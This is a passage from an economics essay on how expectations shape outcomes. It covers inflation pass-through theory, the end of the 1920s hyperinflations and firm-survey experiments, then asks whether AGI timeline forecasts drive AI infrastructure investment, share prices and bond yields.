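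When *g* is 1, the same reasoning gives no answer, because any forecast comes true if demand is neither raising nor lowering inflation. People therefore cannot work out what to expect from the Phillips curve alone. They need other evidence, most obviously how much the government means to borrow and whether the central bank will print the money. On this view, a 10% inflation that seems to have a momentum of its own may persist only because people correctly expect the policy behind it to continue. If they were convinced that the policy had changed, they would revise their forecasts and prices without first needing to see years of low inflation.

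Lucas and Sargent also used the idea to criticize early estimates of the pass-through. Several economists had estimated it at less than 1, but they had no direct record of what people expected, so they assumed that people projected past inflation forward in full. Suppose inflation rises by 2 points, and half of any such rise usually disappears within a year. Well-informed people will expect 1 extra point, and if the true pass-through is 1, they will raise prices by 1 extra point. An economist who assumes they expected 2 will report a pass-through of 0.5. Anyone who infers investors' expectations of AI from past progress, without asking them, could make the same error.

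In Lucas's model of rational expectations, people know the relevant probabilities from the start. Hall and Sargent concede that he did not ask how people might have learned them. Phelps never fully accepted rational expectations. He pointed out that to forecast inflation, each person has to forecast what others expect, what others think others expect, and so on without end. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that rational expectations became the standard assumption in theory, but that empirical studies still find that people's expectations are partly backward-looking.

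### How four hyperinflations ended

The two theories differ on how an inflation ends. If expectations follow past inflation, they should come down slowly, with high unemployment in the meantime. Sargent called this the "momentum" view and cited a popular estimate of what it implied for the United States around 1980: lowering inflation by one percentage point would cost $220 billion of output, in an economy of about $2,500 billion. If expectations follow policy, a government that convincingly changes its policy should be able to stop inflation quickly, with much smaller losses of output and jobs. Sargent looked for evidence in Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany, which all had hyperinflation in the early 1920s.

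Prices in Austria more than doubled in August 1922 and rose by another 82% in September. In October they fell by 8%, though anyone projecting the recent past forward would have expected them to nearly double again. The Council of the League of Nations had taken up Austria's case in late August, and the exchange rate had stopped falling almost at once. On 2 October the Austrian government signed an agreement that gave it an international loan. In return it promised to stop running large deficits, set up an independent central bank that could not lend to the government without full security, and accept a commissioner who would check that it kept these promises.

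The timing is hard to reconcile with the momentum view, because expectations about future policy moved prices before the policy took effect. The new central bank did not open until January 1923, and until then the government kept printing money to cover its deficits. Between September and December 1922 the quantity of notes rose by 79% while retail prices fell by 13%. Austrians were choosing to hold far more of their wealth in a currency they had been desperate to get rid of that summer, which makes sense only if they had stopped expecting it to collapse.

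The other three countries followed a similar course. Prices in Hungary stopped soaring in March 1924, as the League put together a rescue much like Austria's. Poland stopped its inflation in January 1924, at first without foreign loans, by moving towards a balanced budget and creating a new central bank. In Germany, where the government was paying for nearly all its spending with new notes, a decree of October 1923 set a fixed limit on how much a new bank could lend the government. The government also cut its workforce by a quarter and obtained relief from its war reparations, and prices stopped rising in late November. For comparison, Sargent includes Czechoslovakia, which had similar neighbours and some of the same difficulties but limited its note issue by law in 1919 and never had a hyperinflation.

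He distinguishes these reforms from isolated acts of restraint. Hungary and Germany had both tried to steady their currencies before, and he argues that they failed because they left the rules for government borrowing unchanged. People could see that the governments would soon start printing money again, so they had no reason to change their forecasts.

Other economists have challenged him, with some success, on how much stopping inflation hurt output and jobs. Garber (1981), in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, followed Germany for longer and found a severe slump that began about a year and a half after the reform. Industrial production fell by 20% in less than a year, and by 1926 unemployment among union members had reached 22%. Wicker (1986), in *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, estimated monthly unemployment in the other three countries.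 He found peaks of just under 13% in Poland, at least 12% in Hungary and 7% in Austria, and concluded that ending the inflations had significant effects on jobs.

But a slump after inflation ends does not prove that expectations were slow to change, and Garber does not think they were. German prices were rising by 500% a week in October 1923, yet interest rates a few months later implied that lenders expected far lower inflation. He blames the slump on the heavy industry that the government had subsidised with newly printed money. When the subsidies ended, firms had to scrap unprofitable plant and workers had to find other jobs. If he is right, Germany would have had a slump even if every citizen had forecast inflation perfectly. His evidence supports the claim that beliefs can change quickly, but counts against the claim that inflation can be ended painlessly.

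The part of the reforms that changed people's minds is harder to identify. Many European countries came out of the war with large deficits and debts, but most escaped hyperinflation. *Uncertainty and Hyperinflation* (2018) attributes the difference to repeated shocks of uncertainty in these four countries, as negotiations dragged on over reparations, borders and the debts of the old Austro-Hungarian empire. The rescues dealt with some of these disputes at the same time as they restricted the central banks, so Austrians may have trusted the crown because the government could no longer print at will, because its creditors had eased their claims, or both.

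The historian Harold James (2024) is more sceptical of the whole lesson. In *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, he points out that stopping the inflation usually took outside help, and that governments had to give up some independence to get it. Poland, the one country that first tried to manage alone, soon relapsed. Its new central bank's foreign reserves dropped from 269 million złoty to 70 million during 1925, after a poor harvest, a tariff war with Germany and a run on the banks. The government fell that November. By Sargent's own figures, the currency eventually settled at about 72% of its January 1924 value, with prices about 50% higher. Poles had believed in the reform when the government announced it, but within two years they had good reason to trust it less.

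These cases are also weak evidence of how quickly people revise their forecasts when inflation is moderate. Sargent thought extreme episodes were the most instructive because they show the basic forces most clearly. Yet Friedman had already expected adjustment to be much faster in countries with very high inflation than at the rates Americans knew. When prices double in a month, people follow news about the central bank because wages left unspent for a week lose about 15% of what they can buy. A household facing 4% inflation loses very little by assuming that inflation will be about the same next year.

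## How strongly expected inflation moves actual inflation

Phelps set the pass-through from expected to actual inflation at 1, meaning that a one-point rise in expected inflation raises actual inflation by one point. Many economists and central bankers still believe the true figure is close to 1, but there is surprisingly little evidence for this. In theory, the pass-through could take almost any value, depending on how firms set prices, and experiments with real firms have mostly found small effects.

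### Why the Phillips curve cannot give the answer

Many models of inflation now use a descendant of Phelps's equation, the New Keynesian Phillips curve:

inflation = κ × output gap + β × expected inflation next period

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it would produce if all prices adjusted freely. κ (kappa) measures how strongly that gap pushes prices up. β (beta) is how much firms value next period's profits relative to this period's, and it is slightly below 1. Werning (2022), in *Expectations and the Rate of Inflation*, explains why β is not the pass-through from expected to actual inflation.

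The equation assumes rational expectations, so firms expect inflation next period only if they expect something to cause it, such as strong demand. That makes it possible to replace expected inflation with its own causes, period after period, until it disappears:

inflation = κ × (the output gap now + all expected future output gaps, discounted)

Neither this version nor the other shows the pass-through, which is the effect of changing expected inflation alone. Both describe the same economy, in which expected inflation cannot change while expected demand stays the same. Someone who saw only this version might conclude that the pass-through is zero.

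Well-known estimates have a similar problem. In 1999 Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated the weight on future inflation at about 0.6 to 0.7, but as Werning notes, they used the inflation that actually followed because they had no data on what anyone had expected. Werning instead lets firms expect any inflation rate, sensible or not, holds their other expectations fixed, and works out what prices they would set.

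### Random and fixed price changes

Suppose prices have been stable and firms suddenly expect 4% inflation. A firm that cannot change its price again for some time will set it a little too high at first, so that the price is about right on average until the next change. Werning calls this overshooting, and the pass-through from expected to actual inflation depends on how far firms overshoot.

If firms expect 4% inflation and each changes its price once a year, a firm changing its price today expects the general price level to climb steadily to 4% above today's level before its next change. The price level would then average 2% above today's over the year, so the firm raises its price by 2%. If a twelfth of firms do this each month, prices in general rise at 2% a year, and the pass-through from expected to actual inflation is 1/2.

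Now suppose that firms change their prices at random times, still once a year on average. A price may last three weeks or three years, and the firm can't know which when it sets the price. It has to allow for its price being stuck while other prices rise by 8% or 12%. Over the time its price might last, the general price level averages 4% above today's, so the firm raises its price by 4%. Inflation is then 4%, and the pass-through is 1. Firms that care less about distant profits raise their prices slightly less, but with realistic numbers the pass-through stays above 0.95.

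Werning derives a formula that covers both cases:

pass-through = average age of the prices now in force / average time a price lasts

With fixed yearly changes, the prices in force are six months old on average and last twelve months, so the pass-through is 1/2. With random changes that average one a year, long-lasting prices make up a large share of those in force at any moment, which raises the average age to twelve months and the pass-through to 1. If price changes depend only on the time since the last one, the pass-through cannot be much below 1/2, and it can exceed 1 if most prices change quickly while a few last for years. How often firms change prices on average does not affect the pass-through. If they did so every two years instead of every year, each firm would raise its price by twice as much, but only half as many would do so in any month.

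Rather than follow a timetable, however, many real firms may wait until a price is clearly wrong. In models of that kind, Werning finds pass-throughs that are very large, very small or even negative. In one version, managers follow a rule such as keeping each price within 5% of its ideal level, and revising the rule takes meetings and analysis. He calculates that if revising the rule costs five times as much as changing a single price, and inflation starts at 2%, managers won't revise it, and the pass-through will be zero, unless expected inflation rises by about 12 percentage points.

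### Near-term forecasts and past inflation

Firms have most reason to care about inflation in the near future. If a firm sets its price once a year, inflation in the first month affects the right price for all twelve months, while inflation in the last month affects only one, so the first month counts twelve times as much. Inflation after the year does not count, because the firm will have set a new price by then. If firms change prices at random times instead, the influence of later inflation fades gradually, but expectations about the very distant future still have no effect of their own.

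Past inflation also affects actual inflation. Suppose inflation has been 4% for years, and a firm that changes its price once a year last set it 2% above the general price level. The general level has since risen by 4%, so the firm's price is now 2% too low. If the firm expects no more inflation, it raises its price by 2% to catch up. If it expects another 4%, it adds 2% for the year ahead and raises its price by 4%. Actual inflation is then the average of past and expected inflation.

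Werning proves that the weights on past and expected inflation add up to 1 if the timing of a firm's price changes depends only on the time since its last change and firms do not discount the future. Any steady rate of inflation can therefore sustain itself, as long as demand is not pushing it up or down. If inflation has been 4% and people expect 4%, it will stay at 4%, and the same is true of 10%.

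In the earlier example of a demand surge, the pass-through was 1/2 and the other half of each price rise followed the central bank's 2% target, which gradually drew inflation back. With the same pass-through in Werning's model, the other half follows past inflation, which does not draw inflation towards any particular rate. Inflation may therefore never go away by itself, even when the pass-through is low.

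### Experiments with Italian firms

To measure the pass-through directly, researchers need to change some firms' forecasts without changing anything else. The Bank of Italy has come close to doing this in its quarterly survey of about 1,000 firms with at least 50 employees. Until 2012, it told all of them the latest inflation figures before asking for their forecasts. It then stopped telling a randomly chosen third, while the rest still saw the latest publicly available rates for Italy and the euro area.

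*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2018) compares firms that were shown inflation figures with firms that were not. Telling a firm that inflation was one percentage point higher raised its inflation forecast for the next year by 0.57 points. When Italian inflation fell from 2.5% in late 2012 to below zero in 2015, the informed firms noticed sooner, and by the end of 2014 their average forecast was half a point lower than the other firms'. Because the informed firms were chosen at random, later differences in behaviour between the two groups should come from the information.

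The effect on prices was small. Firms that expected one point more inflation reported price rises 0.2 points higher after a quarter. This effect is larger than it looks, because even if inflation had risen by the full point, only about a quarter of a point would have shown up by then. But the difference had disappeared two quarters later. The firms were reporting changes over the previous twelve months, so a lasting increase would still have been visible. In an earlier experiment in New Zealand, each extra point of expected inflation raised prices by only about 0.1% after six months.

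Employment responded more strongly. Firms that expected inflation to be one percentage point higher had cut their workforce by about 0.5% after six months and 1% after a year, and they planned to invest less. The published version of *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* reports that they also reduced their capital. Managers who expected higher inflation also expected more expensive raw materials, weaker demand for their products and a worse Italian economy, which explains the cuts. They treated inflation as bad news, so the experiment changed their other expectations as well as their inflation forecasts.

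The same rise in expected inflation had very different effects from late 2014, after the European Central Bank had cut interest rates as far as it thought it could. One extra point of expected inflation now raised firms' prices by about 0.7 points, and the effect lasted for at least three quarters. Firms that expected higher inflation no longer cut jobs, and they planned to invest more. One possible reason is that inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms if interest rates do not rise with it. Another is that managers now took inflation as a sign of strong demand. Coibion and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

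Rosolia (2024), in *Do Firms Act on Their Inflation Expectations?*, re-examined the Italian experiment and questioned the usual way of analysing it. The same news raises some firms' forecasts and lowers others'. If firms are told that inflation is 1%, one that expected 3% lowers its forecast by two points, while one that expected 0% raises its forecast by one. Suppose there are equal numbers of both, and only the second kind acts on its forecasts, raising prices by half a point for each extra point of inflation it expects. The average forecast then falls by half a point and the average price rises by a quarter of a point. Dividing the price change by the forecast change would give a pass-through of −0.5, even though neither kind of firm cuts its prices because it expects higher inflation. In an earlier version, *Does information about current inflation affect expectations and decisions?*,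 Rosolia argued that the standard estimates probably don't measure cause and effect. According to Werning, that version estimated the pass-through at zero.

Experiments of this kind also miss feedback between firms. If all firms expected more inflation, each would see the others' prices rise and might revise its own forecast again. Comparing informed with uninformed firms cannot capture this, because both groups operate in the same economy. Macaulay (2026), in *The Causal Effects of Heterogeneous Expectation Formation in General Equilibrium*, proposes a way to estimate this feedback by combining experimental results with a model. Using an experiment on European firms, he finds that if prices last five quarters on average, the economy-wide effect of inflation expectations is 6% larger than rational expectations would imply. If prices last two years, it is 21% larger. But he uses the model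 in which firms change prices at random times, so his calculation cannot show whether that model's high pass-through is realistic.

### Rudd's challenge and the reply

In September 2021, as American inflation was climbing, the Federal Reserve economist Jeremy Rudd published *Why Do We Think That Inflation Expectations Matter for Inflation?* He reviewed the theory and evidence behind the conventional view that expected inflation drives actual inflation, and concluded that it rests on "extremely shaky foundations". He warned that following it uncritically could lead to serious policy errors.

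Marginal Revolution's *Do inflation expectations matter for inflation?* (2021) objected that Rudd had left out survey evidence that expectations affect what households and firms do. Econbrowser's *One Year Ahead CPI Inflation Expectations* (2021) accepted many of his arguments but held that expectations still matter and that the question is how much. The survey evidence does not fully answer Rudd, because a firm can act on its expectations without raising prices. Over the whole Italian experiment, the lasting effect of expecting more inflation was that firms cut jobs, which does not obviously add to inflation.

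Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025) make the fullest case for the conventional view in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, a review of recent research. They argue that economists have often looked at the wrong people's forecasts. Between 1978 and 2025, American households' one-year forecasts, together with unemployment, accounted for 72% of the variation in inflation. With professional forecasts instead, the figure was 27%. When they included households' one-year and five-year forecasts together, only the one-year forecasts mattered, as Werning's theory predicts. They use households' forecasts in place of firms', which have been available only since 2018.

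However, the same calculation links each extra point of expected inflation to 1.5 points of actual inflation. If that were the effect of expectations alone, every rise in expectations would cause an even larger rise in inflation, and prices would have run out of control long ago. Coibion and Gorodnichenko acknowledge that the figure mixes the effect of expectations with that of supply shocks, which are sudden changes in the cost or availability of goods. American households' forecasts closely follow the price of petrol. When oil prices rise, drivers expect more inflation, but measured inflation would rise anyway because it includes the price of petrol.

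### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic was the biggest test of these ideas in forty years. American prices rose by 7.5% in the year to January 2022. According to Coibion and Gorodnichenko, the rise in household expectations during 2021 can account for the start of the surge, while unemployment alone cannot. From 2022, inflation rose above what those expectations would predict, and they attribute most of the difference to blocked supply chains and the jump in natural gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. They largely agree with a 2023 study by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard on the importance of supply shocks, but they give expectations a much bigger role.

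Their own estimates show that it is hard to establish how big a part expectations played. The table gives the extra inflation associated with a one-percentage-point increase in household inflation expectations between January 2020 and February 2025, after controlling for unemployment and various measures of supply.

| Supply measures included | Extra inflation per point expected |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
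| Supply-chain pressure | 1.07 |
| Supply-chain pressure and food price inflation | 0.70 |
| Supply-chain pressure and world fertiliser prices | 0.71 |
| Supply-chain pressure and world food prices | 0.32 |

Coibion and Gorodnichenko think the figure falls because supply shocks affect inflation partly through expectations: people see food and petrol become more expensive, expect more inflation, and firms throughout the economy raise their prices. But the figures would be the same if expectations had little effect and mostly reflected the prices people were already paying. Comparing countries does not show which explanation is right. Bolivia controlled or subsidised prices for 60% of what its consumers bought, and its inflation peaked at 3.1%, against about 10% in neighbouring countries. These measures may have kept expectations down, but they also kept prices down directly.

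High long-term inflation expectations did not raise actual inflation. By early 2025, American households on average expected inflation of about 8% a year over the next five years, but actual inflation had fallen to around 2.5%.

In the textbook loop, workers who expect 5% inflation ask for 5% more pay. The surge departed from the loop most clearly at this step. Hajdini, Knotek and colleagues (2025), in *Low Pass-Through from Inflation Expectations to Income Growth Expectations*, tested the link in March 2022 with more than 6,000 American consumers. They randomly gave people different facts about inflation or wages, an irrelevant fact about the population, or nothing. An extra percentage point of expected inflation raised the income growth people expected by only 0.2 points. It made them more likely to look for a better-paid job, but no more likely to ask their employer for a raise. Coibion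 and Gorodnichenko report similarly weak links among firms in New Zealand, France and Norway. They conclude that there was little scope for a wage-price spiral, in which wages and prices keep pushing each other up, though they are unsure whether this would hold if inflation stayed high for longer.

American inflation then fell with very little change in unemployment. If the pass-through from expected to actual inflation were 1 and nothing else had changed, lowering inflation would have required a slump. A lower pass-through combined with trust in the central bank's target would explain the fall. So would favourable supply shocks, the explanation Coibion and Gorodnichenko prefer. Cheaper fuel and the recovery of supply chains would have lowered both inflation and expectations, just as the earlier shocks had raised both.

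### Finding a change in forecasts that nothing else explains

Economists cannot use the surge to measure how much expected inflation moves actual inflation, because the events that moved expectations also moved prices directly. They need a change in forecasts unrelated to the fundamentals, meaning costs, demand and anything else that would affect inflation even if nobody made a forecast.

In early 2025, American Democrats expected inflation of nearly 10% over the next year and Republicans expected about zero, although both paid the same prices. Comparing their spending would not show the effect of these forecasts, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The Italian survey is more informative because the managers who saw the figures were chosen at random, but they changed their expectations about demand and costs as well as inflation.

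The same test applies to AI, where a powerful new model can lead people both to forecast an earlier date for AGI and to invest more. Better evidence would come from showing randomly chosen investors a forecast with an earlier date, or from a published date that moved because someone corrected an arithmetic error. Researchers would also have to ask what else investors inferred from the forecast. An investor who reads that AGI is five years away may also expect fierce competition or government intervention, and could decide to invest less.

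## Whether AI forecasts move money and talent

AI forecasts can fulfil themselves through investment only if they change what somebody spends. To test whether they do, it helps to ask which forecasts the people who commit the money rely on, and what those people did when a forecast changed for reasons unrelated to their own results.

### The size of the spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the five companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers.

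| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

None of the companies had published a figure for 2027, so that estimate is based on their contracts, leases and statements about growth. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses and other assets unrelated to AI. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore think the trend clearly shows an AI boom but the level is hard to interpret.

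The trend continued in the third quarter of 2026, the latest reported. The four largest spenders (all but Oracle) spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet alone had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts this at an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms. Goldman Sachs's baseline projection is $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. Both projections average about $1.3 trillion a year.

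### Dates, trends and demand

There are several kinds of AI forecast. A timeline forecast gives a date for AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). A scaling forecast extends a trend, such as the gain in capability from each doubling of compute, without dating any milestone. A demand forecast estimates how much customers will pay for AI services or for the computers that run them. Someone who thinks AGI is unrealistic can still build data centres because they believe a demand forecast.

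When company leaders explain their spending to investors, they mostly talk about demand. In October 2026 Amazon said that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence on calls with investors, had recorded no mentions for Amazon or Google.

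Meta is the main exception. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that "the fastest assumptions" about timelines had proved most accurate, according to *Meta shares jump as AI fuels ad sales, outweighing big capital costs*. CTech reports that on another call he said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five or seven. He thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases.

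Zuckerberg's argument depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives early, and hardly on the median forecast, which is the one people usually quote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 20% chance of superintelligence within three years and expects to lose $500 billion if that happens and it is unprepared. Its expected loss is $100 billion, so extra capacity is worth buying at any price below that. If the median forecast then slips by three years but the chance of early arrival falls only to 15%, the expected loss is still $75 billion, and a company that had planned to spend $60 billion would still do so.

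Even Meta gives other reasons for investing. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that the company's strong business "enables us to invest heavily" in AI (Meta 2025). A year later he cited demand. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* quotes him as saying that there was "nowhere near enough compute" and that other companies were offering to buy Meta's capacity at a premium. Such offers also make overbuilding less risky, since a company can sell capacity it does not yet need. In October 2026 Meta added a technical forecast, saying that its Muse models were expensive to run but that it expected their cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year.

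Earnings calls are imperfect evidence of motives. Shareholders want to hear about paying customers, so an executive who privately expects AGI in 2029 has good reason to talk about cloud revenue instead. A forecast of AGI can also be a forecast of profits. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

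### How much a believer should invest

The Wachters' model gives an idea of how strongly a forecast ought to affect a company that believes it. In the model, AI companies face some probability *p* that their productivity will jump next year. The amount of capital they want to hold is proportional to

Ω^(1/(1 − α)), where Ω = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *B*^(1 − α)

Here *B* is the factor by which productivity would jump, which the Wachters put at about 2.7, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much extra output more capital yields. If α is one third, a figure chosen here for illustration, a company that raises *p* from zero to 10% wants 14% more capital. If it raises *p* from zero to 50%, it wants 78% more. If the jump happens, it wants 2.7 times its original capital, other things equal. Belief alone can therefore justify a good deal of investment before capability improves.

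In this simple version, only next year's probability matters. A company that could add data centres instantly would have no reason to start building now for a jump in 2030. When the Wachters make rapid expansion costly, expectations about later years begin to affect investment today. Slow construction therefore delays the effect of AI forecasts but also makes companies respond to more distant ones. Similarly, a firm cares about future inflation only because it cannot keep changing its price.

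The Wachters then reason backwards from spending to beliefs. They calculate that investment on the scale projected for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7, and without a matching rise in profits the companies risk bankruptcy. But they assume that companies invest until the last dollar just pays for itself. Their calculation therefore shows what the companies would have to believe if they are acting rationally, but not whether they got that belief from published forecasts, their own order books or the performance of their latest models.

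### How a forecast could reach the people who pay

Shareholders are the most visible audience for AI forecasts. Meta's shares rose by about 10% in July 2025 as Zuckerberg predicted superintelligence, but Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that profits had also beaten expectations and that better AI recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 5%. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how much of the rise came from the prediction. Company results from October 2026 suggest that shareholders respond mainly to earnings. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, yet Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its total revenue and profit missed expectations. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% for similar reasons. Microsoft did better than expected, and its shares rose by about 4%.

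Lenders matter more as the companies run short of their own cash. The four largest spenders' free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. They increasingly rely on landlords, debt and private credit funds, according to *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's report on a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimates that the biggest technology companies have over half a trillion dollars of data-centre leases that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

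This change makes investment more sensitive to what outsiders believe. A company that builds from its own profits must convince only its board, while one that borrows must also convince a lender. The lender gains nothing extra if AGI arrives early but may lose the whole loan if the data centre's tenant stops paying rent, so lenders care most about demand. The forecasts they hear often come from interested parties. For example, the investment company Brookfield estimates that AI will require $7 trillion of capital, but Quartz's *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says* points out that Brookfield plays a major part in building data centres.

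Chipmakers have to decide whether to believe their customers, because a factory takes years to build and is little use if the orders disappear. In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. According to the research group Epoch AI, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

Two years later TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, did decide to expand. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, announced capital spending of $52–56 billion for 2026, up from $41 billion the year before. Stratechery reports that he admitted he was "very nervous" and that a mistake would be a disaster for TSMC. He had therefore spent three or four months checking with his customers, and with their customers, that the demand was real. Wccftech's *TSMC Sees the AI Frenzy Not Stopping Anytime Soon* adds that he had been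 sceptical until he examined the customers' finances and found them stronger than TSMC's own. In the clearest documented case of a supplier choosing between kinds of forecast, TSMC expanded because it had evidence that customers could pay, after a grand vision of future AI had failed to persuade the industry to build.

Companies may also invest because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The Economist's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom* describes the pressure on Apple, which spent far less on AI than its rivals. Apple returned vast sums to shareholders through buybacks, but its investors still worried that it was falling behind. Fear of falling behind means a forecast can increase spending even by companies that doubt it. If Meta invests because it thinks superintelligence might be close, Google may have to match that spending whatever it thinks about timelines.

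The same competition affects talent. Meta paid what *Meta shares jump* calls "mega salaries" to hire researchers away from other companies for its superintelligence team. Fortune (2025) reports that the team would also have access to "unparalleled compute", so spending on chips helped Meta recruit as well. However, a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not enlarge the field. It grows only if high pay and exciting forecasts draw in people who would otherwise have done something else, and training them takes years. Meta's hiring is good evidence that companies bid up pay for scarce researchers when they expect a great deal from AI, but weak evidence that forecasts increase the total amount of AI research.

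In a few cases the forecaster and the investor are the same person. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and then founded an investment fund with the same name. His forecast clearly moves money, but when a fund buys existing shares in a chip company, the money goes to the previous shareholder, not to the company. The fund can speed up AI only if it buys newly issued shares, or if its purchases push up prices and companies respond by raising more money.

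### Share prices that rise before capability does

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can rise on a forecast long before any AI system improves. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion on the day AGI arrives and will earn nothing until then, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. If they expect AGI in ten years, the company is worth about $39 billion today. If a new forecast convinces them it will take seven, the company is worth about $51 billion, a third more. To raise $5 billion for chips, the owners would then have to sell about 10% of the company instead of about 13%.

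Real companies come close to this example. AI Now points to Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which investors valued at $30 billion within a year of his leaving OpenAI. The only product it had said it would make was a safe superintelligence. An established company such as Microsoft already has customers, so its value depends much less on when AGI arrives. Even so, expectations of AI have greatly affected the stock market. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

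Circular financing can strengthen the effect. For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on that chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales, and shareholders who take these as a sign of independent demand may bid up its share price. The chipmaker can then afford to invest in more developers. Unlike a purely financial bubble, this process produces chips that the developer can use to train models. The forecast of high demand fulfils itself for a while, but fails later if the developer cannot find enough paying customers to fund further chip purchases.

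Finance experts disagree about how dangerous it is for AI suppliers to fund their own customers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Darrell Duffie of Stanford argues that the resulting feedback makes the industry more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke compares the practice with the telecommunications boom of 1999, when Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers, but notes that Nvidia's financing is small relative to its cash flow. Jonathan Parker of MIT sees an advantage in keeping the losses within the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

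*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) suggests treating each part of the industry separately. It divides a share price into a part that future profits can justify and a bubble, which lasts only while investors expect to resell at a higher price. Nvidia had $81.6 billion of revenue in a single quarter, so sales support much of its value. Wang and Chen see more signs of a bubble among privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. If they are right, published timelines should most influence the companies with the least revenue.

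### When the forecasts changed in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning and seemed to have cost far less to make. Epoch AI estimates that a developer renting chips could do a training run about as large as the one for V3, DeepSeek's previous model, for tens of millions of dollars at most. Investors suddenly doubted that AI would need so much hardware, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January.

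The big companies went on to spend 69% more in 2025 than in 2024, so a sharp drop in investors' confidence did not stop the build-out. We can't tell from the totals whether they would have spent even more had DeepSeek never released its model. The companies may still have been acting on forecasts, because DeepSeek had changed some forecasts more than others. If good models were cheaper to build, AGI might arrive sooner, while demand for chips might fall, or might rise if lower prices led people to use AI much more.

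A better test of timeline forecasts came at the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo pushed back his date for AGI by about three years. On the earlier arithmetic, a company that depended wholly on AGI would lose a quarter of its value from such a delay. Yet in January 2026 the four largest spenders planned to invest over $640 billion that year, up from about $360 billion in 2025. By July they had raised their plans to $720–745 billion, although Kokotajlo had by then moved some of his dates earlier again. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity and had nothing to do with timelines.

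This is evidence against a strong and immediate effect of published timelines on the largest companies, but a weaker effect is still possible. Executives may have trusted their own forecasts over Kokotajlo's, or thought an early arrival still likely enough to prepare for. They had also signed contracts that they could not easily cancel. Both episodes occurred while models were improving and revenue was rising, which may have hidden a modest reduction in investment.

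A survey from earlier in 2025 supports the same conclusion. AI Now cites a poll of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Companies doubled their spending the following year, which they would hardly have done if they had been guided by the median expert.

### What bond markets reveal

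Financial markets might show what investors believe about AI even if investors never mention it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that long-term interest rates should rise if many people come to expect that advanced AI will either make them much richer soon or kill them. Either belief gives people less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates after inflation to attract savings.

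Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether news about AI moves these rates. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A yield is the interest rate a bond pays at its current price. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

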